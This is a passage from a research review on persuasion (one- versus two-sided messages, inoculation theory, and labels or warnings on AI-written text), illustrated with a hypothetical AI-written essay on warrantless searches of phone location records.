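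When people request an essay they disagree with, their reason for requesting it probably matters most. A student who has to argue the police side may consider its arguments more fairly, as Greenwald's students did, and move a few points towards it, especially if she writes part of the essay herself. A privacy lawyer rehearsing her replies looks for weaknesses in the same essay and may become more certain that she is right. The tuition experiment suggests that even people who write the arguments themselves usually remain opposed.

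People who are undecided when they request an essay seem likely to change their views most, since they have few objections ready and may take their own draft as evidence of what they think. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and found an effect of about 5 points. But undecided people may also be more likely to ask for both sides, and then the essay would not be one-sided.

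An assistant that leans the same way for all its users would push them in one direction, and Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. People who request essays choose which side the essay takes, so their shifts can offset each other. If 1,000 undecided people request essays for warrantless searches and another 1,000 request essays against them, and each person moves 5 points towards the side they requested, average support stays the same but the two groups end up 10 points further apart.

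## Experiments that add the opposing argument to a message

Anyone writing an essay, whether a person or an AI assistant, must choose whether to mention the other side. Psychologists call this choice message sidedness. They ran their first large experiment on it during the Second World War, when the US Army was trying to change its soldiers' minds.

### Soldiers and the length of the Pacific war

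In early 1945 the Army worried that its troops expected Japan to collapse soon after Germany, and it ordered programmes to impress on them how much fighting remained. Some producers wanted to present only the evidence for a long war, because mentioning opposing evidence might raise doubts. Others thought that soldiers who expected a short war would rehearse their own arguments during such a programme and resent hearing none of them. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested both approaches. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints their 1949 account.

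The researchers used two radio recordings in which a commentator concluded that the war with Japan would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. The one-sided version ran for 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the determination of its people, and the fact that American troops had not yet fought most of its army. The other version added four minutes on American naval victories, Japanese shipping losses and other reasons to expect a short war. The commentator in effect argued that defeating Japan would be hard even allowing for these points, but didn't rebut them one by one.

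In each of eight training companies, the researchers randomly chose one platoon to hear the one-sided version, another to hear both sides, and a third as a control group. The men answered a general opinion survey a week before the broadcast. Afterwards they filled in a second questionnaire, which the researchers presented as a survey about the programme. Both were anonymous, so the researchers matched each man's answers by details such as date of birth and years of schooling. This left 625 men, 214 in each programme group and 197 in the control group.

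The researchers counted a soldier as having changed his mind if his estimate of the war's length moved by at least half a year. They subtracted the percentage who moved to a shorter estimate from the percentage who moved to a longer one, then subtracted the control group's net percentage. The table shows the results.

| Soldiers | One side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a war of less than two years | 36% | 48% |
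| Expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

The two versions had almost the same effect overall, because about three in four men expected a short war and the gains and losses balanced out. The researchers concluded that presenting both sides works better for educated people and those who disagree with the message, while presenting one side works better for less educated people and those who already agree.

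Most of this pattern comes from one small group. Among men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war, the one-sided version had a net effect of 64% and the two-sided version −3%. In the other three combinations of schooling and prior opinion, the two-sided version did better by 7 to 15 percentage points. That small group probably had fewer than 30 men per programme. The researchers calculated that such a large difference would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but they seem to have treated the men as independent, although the men listened in platoons.

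Both recordings left out the possibility that the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan. This was in the news because the Soviets had just announced that they would not renew their non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked what the programme had missed, 23% of those who heard both sides mentioned Russia, compared with 13% of those who heard one. Adding the other side also helped less among the men most likely to notice the omission. It raised the net effect by 7 points among those who expected a short war with a great deal of Russian help, and by 16 points among those who expected a short war without it. These groups had only 66 to 86 men each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the researchers plausibly suggest that listeners expect a programme to be complete if it seems to weigh everything, but not if it openly argues for one side.

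### Answered and unanswered objections

Later research replaced education and prior opinion with a simpler distinction, whether the message answers the objections it raises. Mike Allen's *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (1991) found that two-sided messages persuade more than one-sided messages if they refute the opposing argument, and less if they only mention it. Allen had also used the elaboration likelihood model to predict that the audience's prior opinion would decide which form worked, much as the Army experiment suggested, but the pooled results did not support this. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, published a year earlier by Allen and colleagues, found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 different messages, so it doesn't seem to depend on the wording of one or two texts.

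The largest meta-analysis, published by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe in 1999, covered 107 comparisons with 20,111 participants. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises the results. Across 42 studies, refutational messages, which answer the opposing argument, were more persuasive than one-sided ones by the equivalent of a correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, non-refutational messages, which mention the opposing argument without answering it, were less persuasive than one-sided ones by 0.05. With the standard deviation of 25 points used earlier, answering an objection adds about 4 points to a message's effect on a 100-point scale, and mentioning one without answering it removes about 2.5.

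Those averages include advertisements, which follow a different pattern. An advertisement that admits a flaw in the product gains credibility and is about as persuasive as one that doesn't, perhaps because people expect advertisers to hide flaws. On other topics, O'Keefe found that messages that answered objections were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided ones, while messages that left objections unanswered were less persuasive and no more credible. If advertisements bring the average closer to zero, the penalty for leaving an objection unanswered in a political essay may be somewhat larger than 2.5 points.

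### Why an answer might help

One explanation, called the discounting hypothesis, is that people discount what they hear from anyone with a reason to mislead them. An author who brings up an inconvenient fact seems more honest, so readers discount the rest of the message less. Allen judged that his results fitted this hypothesis. But it doesn't explain on its own why an unanswered objection makes a message less persuasive, since admitting a weakness without answering it should look at least as honest as admitting it and then rebutting it.

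The objections themselves probably account for the rest. Some readers of the phone-records essay will think of privacy on their own. They may find the objection less convincing if the essay answers it, but if the essay concedes the point and moves on, its author seems to agree with them. Readers who had not thought of privacy learn of the objection either way, but only the refutational version also gives them a reason to dismiss it. That reason may still be useful when they meet the objection again, which is the subject of research on inoculation.

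A third possible explanation, which is hard to rule out, is that a reply to an objection adds another argument for the conclusion, and messages with more argument tend to persuade more. In 18 other studies that *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reviews, messages that fully stated their supporting arguments had a persuasive advantage of 0.14 over less complete ones. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the one-sided essay an extra supporting argument as long as the objection and reply combined.

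How long the advantage lasts depends on the explanation for it. In another experiment that Schramm reprints, Hovland and Walter Weiss had 61 Yale students read articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. Some were told that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, the net share of cases in which opinions moved towards the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, it was 12.3% for trusted sources and 14.0% for distrusted ones. If answering an objection works mainly by making the author seem honest, the advantage could likewise vanish within a month, but if it works by weakening the objection, the advantage might last as long as readers remember the reply.

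### The privacy objection with and without a reply

An assistant could add the following paragraph to the essay for warrantless searches of phone location records.

> Location records also reveal a great deal about innocent people. The log that places a robber outside a credit union can also show that his neighbour visits a cancer clinic every Tuesday and a mosque every Friday, and the police could look at it without anyone's permission. But robberies leave victims frightened, and detectives who don't have a suspect's name or fingerprints need some other way to begin their search.

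The last sentence changes the subject without answering the worry about the neighbour. Readers who already had that worry have no less reason for it, and those who had never considered the neighbour now have a vivid picture of the harm. Based on O'Keefe's averages, this paragraph should make the essay less persuasive.

The refutational version keeps the first two sentences and replaces the third.

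> Location records also reveal a lot about innocent people. The log that places a robber outside a credit union can show that his neighbour visits a cancer clinic every Tuesday and a mosque every Friday, and the police could look without anyone's permission. But detectives have little time to read the logs of people they don't suspect. In the Virginia robbery, they started with 19 anonymous phones and identified only three people.

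This paragraph reassures worried readers that the police will look at many dots on a map but learn few names. Its concrete case and numbers also make the essay seem well informed. Careful readers may notice that the officers in Virginia had a warrant, and that an officer with a grudge would have plenty of time to read a neighbour's log, but readers who skim probably won't. For them, the paragraph should make the essay more persuasive than one that never mentioned privacy.

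If the one-sided essay raises support by 4 points, O'Keefe's averages, taken literally, imply a rise of about 1.5 points with the unanswered objection (4 − 2.5) and 8 points with the answered one (4 + 4). It seems implausible that adding four sentences would double an essay's effect. Many of the underlying studies were small, and some probably used longer or stronger refutations, so the ranking of the three versions is better supported than the size of the differences between them.

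The averages also suggest a different reading of Claude's growing tendency to acknowledge opposing perspectives, since Anthropic's count includes both answered and unanswered objections. Let *p* be the share of added objections that the essays answer. If every answered objection adds 4 points and every unanswered one removes 2.5, the average change is

4*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*)

which is zero when *p* is 2.5 / 6.5, or about 38%. If assistants answer more than 38% of the objections they raise in persuasive essays, acknowledging the other side more often would make those essays more persuasive on average. An assistant told to write a persuasive essay has every reason to answer them, so the true share may well be higher than that.

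### From the average to a single essay

The averages are a poor guide to how any particular essay will affect its readers. *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O’Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pooled 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing a message, such as whether to tell a story, use humour or include the opposing side. The typical choice had an average effect of about 0.10. The choice of whether to include the opposing side had the smallest average effect, at −0.002.

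That near-zero figure combines the gains from answering objections with the losses from leaving them unanswered, which roughly cancel out across the research as a whole. Weighting O'Keefe's earlier results by the number of studies gives almost exactly the same figure: (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) / 107 = 0.001. Including the other side can therefore make a difference even though the average is near zero.

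O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated how much the effect of sidedness varies between studies. The 95% confidence interval, the plausible range for the average effect, runs from −0.035 to 0.030. The 95% prediction interval, the plausible range for the next individual study, runs from −0.277 to 0.273. On the 100-point scale, the average effect is within about 2 points of zero, but adding the other side to a given message might lower or raise its effect by 14 points.

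Knowing whether the essay answers objections narrows this range, but probably only a little. O'Keefe and Hoeken repeated the calculation under particular conditions, such as one type of audience or message, for the 15 choices with enough studies. The average effect was statistically significant in 52 of these conditions, and in 49 of those 52 the prediction interval still included both positive and negative values.

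If the effects of answered objections average 0.08, follow a bell curve, and vary as widely as the effects of sidedness in general, adding an answered objection would make about 72% of essays more persuasive and the rest less. An unanswered objection would make about 64% less persuasive, so an assistant that adds an unanswered privacy paragraph to weaken the phone-records essay would have about a 36% chance of strengthening it. The average still matters to a company whose assistant writes thousands of essays. Someone deciding about one essay would learn more by testing both versions on a few hundred readers, though a test that size would detect only a large difference.

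The median study in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review had only 161 participants. By their calculation, a study needs about 780 to reliably detect a correlation of 0.10, and by the same method, about 1,200 to detect one of 0.08. They also warn that selective publication may have exaggerated the average effects, small as they are.

These experiments compare one version of a message with another and don't measure how persuasive either is. If two versions of the phone-records essay each raised support by 7 points, the difference between them would be zero, even though both had changed many readers' minds.

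### Readers with moral objections

Many people regard privacy or free speech as a matter of right and wrong, and moral views are unusually hard to change. Mengran Xu and Richard Petty tested whether people with such views are more receptive to an opposing message when it acknowledges their side. *When people hold morally-based attitudes, two-sided messages can encourage them to consider* (Young, 2021) describes their experiments, one of which concerned the freedom of Nazis to speak in American high schools.

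In tests on two topics, 375 participants read messages against their own view. Those who opposed letting Nazis speak read arguments for allowing it, and those who supported gun control read arguments against it. Some participants read only these arguments, while others also read an acknowledgement of a point for their own side, such as that a Nazi speaker might be too much for high school students. Participants with a stronger moral basis for their view were less open to reconsidering it after the one-sided message, but this link disappeared among those who read the acknowledgement.

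The acknowledgement seems to have been a simple concession with no rebuttal, which O'Keefe's meta-analysis found less persuasive on average than a one-sided message. The two results are compatible because Xu and Petty found the benefit in how open people said they were to reconsidering, without a corresponding change in their attitudes. Someone can be willing to reconsider warrantless searches, do so, and still oppose them. The concession also helped most among people with strong moral views, who are a minority of readers on many issues, so an average across all readers could hide the benefit.

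The concession has to be respectful. In a follow-up study, a message that attributed weak reasons to the other side, such as that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises, worked no better than a one-sided message. An essay on phone records that reduces the case for privacy to embarrassment about pizza orders would probably fail in the same way with readers who worry about police tracking mosque attendance. Participants seemed to respond to respect for their view, since the benefit depended on how much they appreciated that the speaker acknowledged it.

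In later experiments with 963 people, Xu and Petty found a similar pattern for strong opinions on less moral topics and for opinions tied to political identity. A study of outdoor mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic came closer to measuring behavior. Among people who did not think everyone should always wear a mask, the two-sided message increased openness to more mask-wearing and the stated intention to wear a mask more often, but the study did not measure whether they followed through.

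These experiments suggest that the unanswered privacy paragraph will affect readers differently. A civil libertarian who would normally stop at the second sentence may keep reading because the author seems to understand the objection. An undecided reader without strong moral views may just gain a reason to oppose the policy. A concession that keeps opponents reading could make up for some of the support it loses among everyone else, but experiments that require people to read to the end can't detect this benefit.

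Results on changing beliefs are less favorable to two-sided messages. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed that homeopathy works. The two-sided messages told them that some individual studies support homeopathy but that the evidence as a whole shows it is no better than a placebo. The third experiment included a one-sided message about the overall evidence, and the two-sided messages changed no more people's stated beliefs than that message did. Like readers who oppose restricting civil liberties, these participants started out disagreeing with the message's conclusion, although belief in a remedy differs from a view about rights.

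The same experiments tested whether the order matters. In the first two, people were more likely to give up their belief if they read about the favourable studies first. But halfway through, the researchers had asked them how far they trusted research on homeopathy. Those who had just read the favourable studies said they trusted it, and may then have found it awkward to reject such research soon afterwards. The third experiment left out that question, and the order made no difference. Newspaper readers aren't asked such a question partway through an essay, so it probably matters little whether the privacy paragraph comes near the beginning or the end. Xu and Petty, however, found that acknowledging the reader's side helped more at the end of a message than at the start.

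### Less persuasive or better informed

None of these experiments used AI-written text. Researchers have varied the model, the strategy and the number of facts in AI-written persuasion, but apparently no published study has given readers versions of one AI-written essay that omit, concede or answer the same objection. The three forms may well rank in the same order when an AI writes them, since readers often can't tell AI-written text from human writing. The size of the differences is harder to predict, because an assistant can write a fluent reply to almost any objection, including one that has no good answer, and this might increase the advantage of answering the objection.

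Some people want assistants to include the other side to make the essay less persuasive, because they fear its effect on support for a restriction. Others want readers to understand what they would be giving up, whatever they then decide. Including an objection without answering it serves both aims on average. Answering the objection may serve only the second, since readers learn of the objection but are also more likely to support the policy.

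Suppose, with invented figures for readers' knowledge, that an experiment had these results:

| Version of the essay | Change in support | Can describe the privacy objection |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | +4 points | 40% |
| Objection unanswered | +1.5 points | 70% |
| Objection answered | +8 points | 70% |

Someone who wants less persuasion would rank the answered version last, behind the one-sided essay, while someone who wants informed readers would rank it equal to the unanswered version. Anyone who wants informed readers should also ask whether the essay's reply to the objection is sound. If most readers of the answered version concluded from what happened in Virginia that police don't need a warrant to restrain them, they would know of the objection but overestimate how well the essay answered it. A researcher could test for this by asking readers who or what had required the officers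 to narrow their list.

The Army programmes show that a message can give people more of the relevant facts and still move more of them towards the wrong answer. The programmes forecast at least two more years of war, but Japan surrendered about three months after Germany. Among soldiers who had expected a short war, the two-sided version moved more of them towards the mistaken forecast than the one-sided version did.

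In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe doubts that persuaders generally have to choose between arguing well and arguing effectively. Stating the conclusion openly had a persuasive advantage of 0.10 across 17 studies, and naming the sources of information had an advantage of 0.07 across 13. Answering objections also had an advantage. Rules requiring an assistant to state a clear thesis, cite evidence and reply to the other side would therefore improve its essay as an argument and probably make it more persuasive too.

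The exception is careful reading, which favours strong arguments over weak ones. To help readers judge the phone-records essay on its merits, an assistant could encourage scrutiny, for example by stating the privacy objection in full and pointing out that the Virginia officers had a warrant. The essay would lose support only to the extent that its arguments are weak. But it would also be worse advocacy than the user asked for, and the user could delete the sentence about the warrant before anyone else read it.

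## Inoculation experiments and what readers do with the opposing case later

Someone who reads the phone-records essay may hear a privacy lawyer argue the other side a few days later. In most experiments on message sidedness, researchers ask for opinions as soon as people finish the message. In a few, they wait until participants have also met the opposing case. The results suggest that two essays with the same immediate effect can have very different effects once readers have heard the other side.

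### A reply one week later

Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an early test in 1953, which Severin and Tankard describe in *Communication Theories* (1979). Two recorded radio programmes argued that Russia was at least five years away from making atomic bombs in large numbers. The one-sided programme said that Russia lacked crucial secrets, effective spies and enough industry. The other programme also briefly mentioned Russia's uranium mines, its many top scientists and its industrial growth since the war.

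Several weeks after estimating the date, participants heard one of the programmes. A week later, half of each group heard a different speaker argue that Russia had probably developed the bomb already. Some of this speaker's arguments had not been mentioned in the two-sided programme. Everyone then gave a new estimate. The table shows the net share of people who moved towards the programmes' conclusion.

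| Programme | Heard no reply | Heard the reply |
|---|---|---|
| One side only | 64% | 2% |
| Both sides | 69% | 61% |

Without the reply, the two programmes had similar effects. The reply removed nearly all of the one-sided programme's effect but only about an eighth of the two-sided programme's. The resulting gap of 59 percentage points is very large for persuasion research, but it comes from one topic and one pair of recordings, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

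### From threat to attack

Lumsdaine and Janis described the people who had heard both sides as "inoculated", and the psychologist William McGuire built a theory on the analogy. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. They stay confident but get no practice defending those beliefs, so a strong argument they cannot avoid may easily change their minds, just as an infection may easily sicken someone who grew up in a germ-free house.

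Suppose a privacy group wants to inoculate people who already think the police should need a warrant for location records. Its article starts with a threat, which in inoculation theory means a sign that the reader's belief is open to attack. The group can warn that police associations will try to change the reader's mind, or an unexpected objection can have the same effect. The article then presents a weakened counterargument, such as a single sentence saying that phone users have already given their location to a company, and refutes it. It might reply that someone who shares her location with a weather app has not agreed to show the police every place she visits. The attack comes some days later, when the reader is given the full essay arguing for warrantless searches.

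When she meets the same argument in the essay, she may remember the group's answer and apply it. By then, the threat may also have prompted her to think of her own reasons for requiring a warrant, which could help her resist arguments the group never mentioned.

### Beliefs that nobody had questioned

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis ran the first inoculation experiment, also published in 1961, on what they called cultural truisms. These are beliefs so widely shared that people almost never hear anyone attack them, such as the belief that frequent toothbrushing is good. Truisms suited a test of a theory about people unprepared to defend their beliefs, because people had little practice in defending truisms and saw no need to. Nearly everyone also started near the top of the belief scale, so an attack could lower belief a lot and a defence could prevent much of that drop.

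Some participants received a refutational defence, which raised objections to a belief and answered them. Others received a supportive defence, which gave only reasons for the belief, and others received no defence. When a strong attack followed a few days later, the refutational group changed their beliefs least.

The original article gave too few statistics to calculate the size of the effect. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, therefore repeated the experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities. Students read essays on the benefits of antibiotics and of investing in education, and two to seven days later they read essays attacking both beliefs. On a 15-point scale, average belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no preparation, 2.40 after supportive essays and 1.40 after refutational ones. The refutational essays prevented a little over a third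 of the drop, and the one-sided supportive essays prevented none of it.

The benefit looks smaller in the final scores. Before the attack, the refutational essays had left students slightly less convinced than the supportive essays (12.91 against 13.38). After it, the inoculated students averaged 11.51 and the others 10.97, a lead of about half a point. The researchers also excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief after the first session, which would have removed any students whose belief a refutational essay had pushed below that cutoff. On antibiotics alone, inoculated students did not resist the attack detectably better than unprepared students, perhaps because the texts were 60 years old.

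### Whether belief in rights is a truism

People tend to accept rights in general terms as unquestioningly as they accept that they should brush their teeth. Nearly all the voters in Prothro and Grigg's survey agreed with broad statements about democracy, but few of them are likely to have had much practice explaining why a minority should be free to criticise the majority. Someone who has always taken privacy for granted may be as unprepared for a clever essay against it as McGuire's students were for an attack on annual check-ups.

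The phone-records policy, by contrast, divided judges and was in the news, so many readers will have heard at least one argument for police access. Because of that exposure, an inoculation article should add less for them than for people who have never heard the issue discussed. An essay might be most persuasive to readers who agree that privacy is a basic right but have never considered whether it covers their phone's location.

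Truisms also change over time. Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original ones on 56 students and found average belief between 6.25 and 11.73, below the 13 they required. They wonder whether people today are more critical and hold more varied beliefs. If so, it may be harder to find the people McGuire had in mind, who have never heard a belief challenged, whether that belief is about health or rights.

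### What the pooled studies found

John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the later research in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). As Fransen and colleagues report the results, inoculated people resisted attacks better than people with no preparation (*f* = 0.21) and better than people who had read only supportive arguments (*f* = 0.11). For two equal groups, *f* is half of *d*, so with a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, these differences are about 10 and 5 points.

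The second comparison matters more for choosing between a one-sided and a refutational essay, but there is less evidence for it. Only about half of the studies included a supportive group, and none of McGuire's own experiments are in the pool because he reported too few statistics. The Dutch replication found a much larger advantage for refutational essays over supportive ones (*f* = 0.26), possibly because it used near-truisms, whereas many later studies used contested topics. Police powers are more like the topics in those later studies.

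Banas and Rains also found that protection was about as strong against an attack several days later as against an immediate one, but that it weakened after about two weeks. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) notes their finding that inoculation protected people against arguments the treatment had not covered.

That last finding conflicts with one of McGuire's experiments. McGuire gave 168 students at the University of Illinois short messages about four health beliefs and told them the study was a test of analytic thinking. The table gives average belief on a 15-point scale.

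| What the students read | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutational defence, then attack with the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutational defence, then attack with new arguments | 9.96 |
| Both defences, then attack with new arguments | 11.25 |

In McGuire's experiment, refuting an argument in advance removed almost 90% of its effect, but it did nothing against new arguments unless students also read reasons for the belief. McGuire explained that the refutation shocks people into taking the supporting reasons seriously. However, the experiment took place in one two-hour session, which left students no time to build their own defences, and his other studies had found some protection against new arguments. The reply in the radio experiment also included new arguments, and the two-sided programme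 still had a lasting effect. Inoculation probably protects somewhat against unfamiliar arguments, but it should work better when an author can guess the opponent's main point and answer it.

### Three readers of the phone-records essay

The method does not depend on which side is right. A police association can prepare its supporters to resist the case for privacy, just as a privacy group can prepare people to resist the case for police access. Suppose, for illustration, that the essay raises an unprepared reader's support by 4 points and the lawyer's talk lowers it by 4. If inoculation weakens an attack as much as it did in the Dutch experiment, it would reduce a 4-point effect to about 2.5.

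On Monday, the reader of a one-sided essay learns about the Virginia robbery and that there was no other lead. On Friday, the lawyer describes a man whose phone log shows visits to a cancer clinic every Tuesday and a mosque every Friday. The reader has never considered this man and has no reply, so the lawyer's talk has its full effect and support returns to where it began (4 − 4 = 0). The essay resembles a supportive defence, which gave the Dutch students no protection.

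A second reader gets the refutational essay, in which officers begin with 19 anonymous phones and learn only three names. When the lawyer mentions the clinic and the mosque, the reader remembers the 19 phones and is less troubled. She ends the week about 1.5 points more supportive than she started (4 − 2.5), even if both essays had the same effect on Monday.

Her defence has two weak spots. The lawyer might raise something the essay never covered, such as an officer who looks up where his former wife has been staying. The lawyer might also explain that the Virginia officers narrowed their list because a warrant required it. That removes the essay's answer, and a reader who feels misled on this point may start to doubt the rest. McGuire's attacks developed the objections at length but, as he describes them, did not dispute the earlier answers the way a live opponent would.

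The third reader saw the privacy group's article the week before. She has already seen the argument that phone users gave their location away, and a reply to it, so the essay moves her by about 2.5 points instead of 4. The article would reduce the essay's effect less if the essay relied on other arguments, such as the suffering of robbery victims.

The privacy group may not need to reach readers before they see the essay. In McGuire's experiment, belief was about the same whether the refutation came after the attack (12.31) or before it (12.16). If the group waits, it can see which arguments the essay makes. But it then has to find the people who read the essay, and some will already have told friends about it or signed a petition.

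How much this difference matters to public opinion depends on how many readers hear the reply. If all of them do, the average change by Friday is 0 points for the one-sided essay and 1.5 for the refutational one. If only one reader in ten does, the averages are 3.6 and 3.75. Preparing readers for rebuttal therefore helps a campaign little when it has no organised opposition, but could help a lot in a heated public debate.

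### Fading, and results outside the laboratory

In the Dutch experiment, the attack came within a week. A debate over a bill can last for months, and someone who read an essay in January may remember in June that it had an answer about privacy but forget what the answer was. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research on three types of inoculation. Memory of the original material was the strongest predictor of whether the protection lasted, and motivation mattered less. Booster sessions generally extended the effect, by varying amounts.

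Few people will attend a booster session on police searches, but repetition may have the same effect, since supporters of a bill who follow its progress will hear their side's answers many times. Casual readers will not, so their protection should weaken along with the essay's own effect, which had halved by day ten in the op-ed experiment.

Some attempts at inoculation fail from the start. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested inoculation messages meant to help people keep their New Year resolutions. The messages made people feel that their resolutions were under threat, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes, confidence or intention to carry on. Feeling a threat is apparently not enough by itself to make inoculation work. Keeping a resolution also takes more than winning an argument, so the result is weaker evidence about opinions on policy.

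The best-known field test used a related method called prebunking, in which people learn to recognise manipulation techniques. In a study published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues ran short prebunking videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of watching, viewers were about 5% better than other users at identifying the technique in a sample headline. The effect was real but small, and it occurred in people who had not signed up for an experiment. The test did not measure whether the videos made viewers more resistant to an argument.

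Fransen and colleagues consider prebunking a different process from McGuire's original inoculation. Prebunking teaches people to spot a bad message on any subject, while McGuire's inoculation strengthens one particular belief. The researchers also point out that people can recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it. An honest, well-argued essay for warrantless searches might contain no trick to spot, in which case prebunking would not help its readers.

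### Better judgment or more suspicion

Resistance to persuasion is good only if the belief deserves protection. Someone inoculated against every argument for police access would count as a success in these experiments, even though they might also reject a narrow and sensible exception, such as access to find a kidnapped child within the hour.

Misinformation researchers have argued over a similar problem. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of online games that teach players how fake news works. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), they found that players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, and no better at telling true headlines from false ones. For example, a player might believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before the game, then 50% and 20%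 afterwards. She would believe fewer false headlines only because she had become more doubtful of all headlines.

A later meta-analysis by Almog Simchon, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) covered more experiments and reached the opposite conclusion, that inoculation does improve people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news. The result still counts as evidence, but confirmation from other teams would strengthen it because van der Linden helped develop some of the games. Zhang (2026), in *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, reports that priming people to look out for political deepfakes helps them question such videos, though this improves their judgment only if they still trust genuine ones.

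Persuasive essays can contain strong or weak arguments, much as headlines can be true or false. Researchers could write two essays for police access, one with sound evidence and one with the flawed point about Virginia, and give both to inoculated and unprepared readers. Suppose the sound essay moves unprepared readers by 5 points and the flawed one by 3. Inoculated readers who move by 3 and 1 have simply become harder to persuade, while those who move by 5 and 0 have become better judges of the argument. Inoculation studies rarely vary the quality of the attack in this way, so it remains unclear which of these effects inoculation has on opinions about policy.

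### Inoculation when an AI does the arguing

No published experiment seems to have given people specific arguments against their view, along with answers, and then had them read an AI-written essay for the other side. Some recent work, such as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), tests general warnings about AI's motives, but these warnings do not give readers answers to particular arguments.

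Other researchers have used AI to deliver the inoculation. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* describes a study in which 65 people used a chatbot and two older methods, reading and writing, on topics such as binge drinking and dental hygiene. The University of Oulu, where some of the researchers work, says the chatbot increased resilience more than either of the other methods, though the reason is unclear. The sample was small, and dental hygiene is almost the same topic McGuire started with. It is harder to say whether a chatbot could prepare people equally well for a dispute about police powers, because many would already have chosen a side.

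There is also some evidence on how people respond to a correction after an AI has persuaded them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants talked to an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory, and their belief in it rose. A corrective debriefing then lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. This fits the first of the three readers, who gives up her new opinion once she hears the other side. But the correction came from the researchers and concerned a false claim, whereas a privacy lawyer is one party to a dispute in which both sides have a case, and she has to reach the reader days later.

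AI counterarguments might also prepare people for claims they have not met yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments run in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory about the event talked to an AI that argued against it, and their belief fell compared with that of control participants. One to two months later, belief in different conspiracy theories was also lower in some analyses but not in others. McGuire's results and the meta-analysis disagree about roughly this kind of transfer to new arguments.

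A direct test with the phone-records essay would need about 4,400 people in each group to reliably detect whether inoculation reduces a 4-point effect to 2.5, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Asking participants for their opinions beforehand as well would reduce that number considerably.

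## Experiments that add a label, a disclaimer or a warning

A caveat might identify the author ("An AI wrote this essay"), describe the essay's purpose ("This essay tries to persuade you and leaves out the other side") or reveal which side the source supports ("The company behind this AI supports the party you oppose"). Unlike inoculation, it doesn't give readers an answer to any particular argument. Researchers have tested all three kinds of caveat since 2024, with quite different results.

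### Naming the author

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, in which messages moved views by an average of 9.74 points, mainly tested the effect of labels. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to the same policy read the same text. One group was told that an expert AI model had generated it, another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

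Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label did not detectably reduce persuasion. Labelled messages shifted views by 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of the 9.74-point effect. It also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

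Without a label, 31% of readers assumed that an AI had written the message, 39% assumed a person had, and the rest were unsure. For some readers, then, the AI label only confirmed what they already believed. The gap between the AI label and the human label was slightly larger, at 1.04 points, but still not significant. Older participants, however, were moved about 3 points less by the message when it had the AI label than when it had the human label.

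The experiment may understate how much an AI label can reduce a message's persuasiveness. The label "expert AI model" sounds almost like a recommendation, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views. Readers of an essay on police powers might react more strongly to a plainer label. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that their messages were hard to discredit because they relied on evidence and logic, which readers can accept from any author. They expect a label to reduce persuasiveness more when AI text imitates a personal story.

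### Announcing an attempt to persuade

A warning about the AI's purpose had a much larger effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Reed Orchinik and David Rand. Before participants talked to an AI, the researchers warned some of them that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In one study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5.

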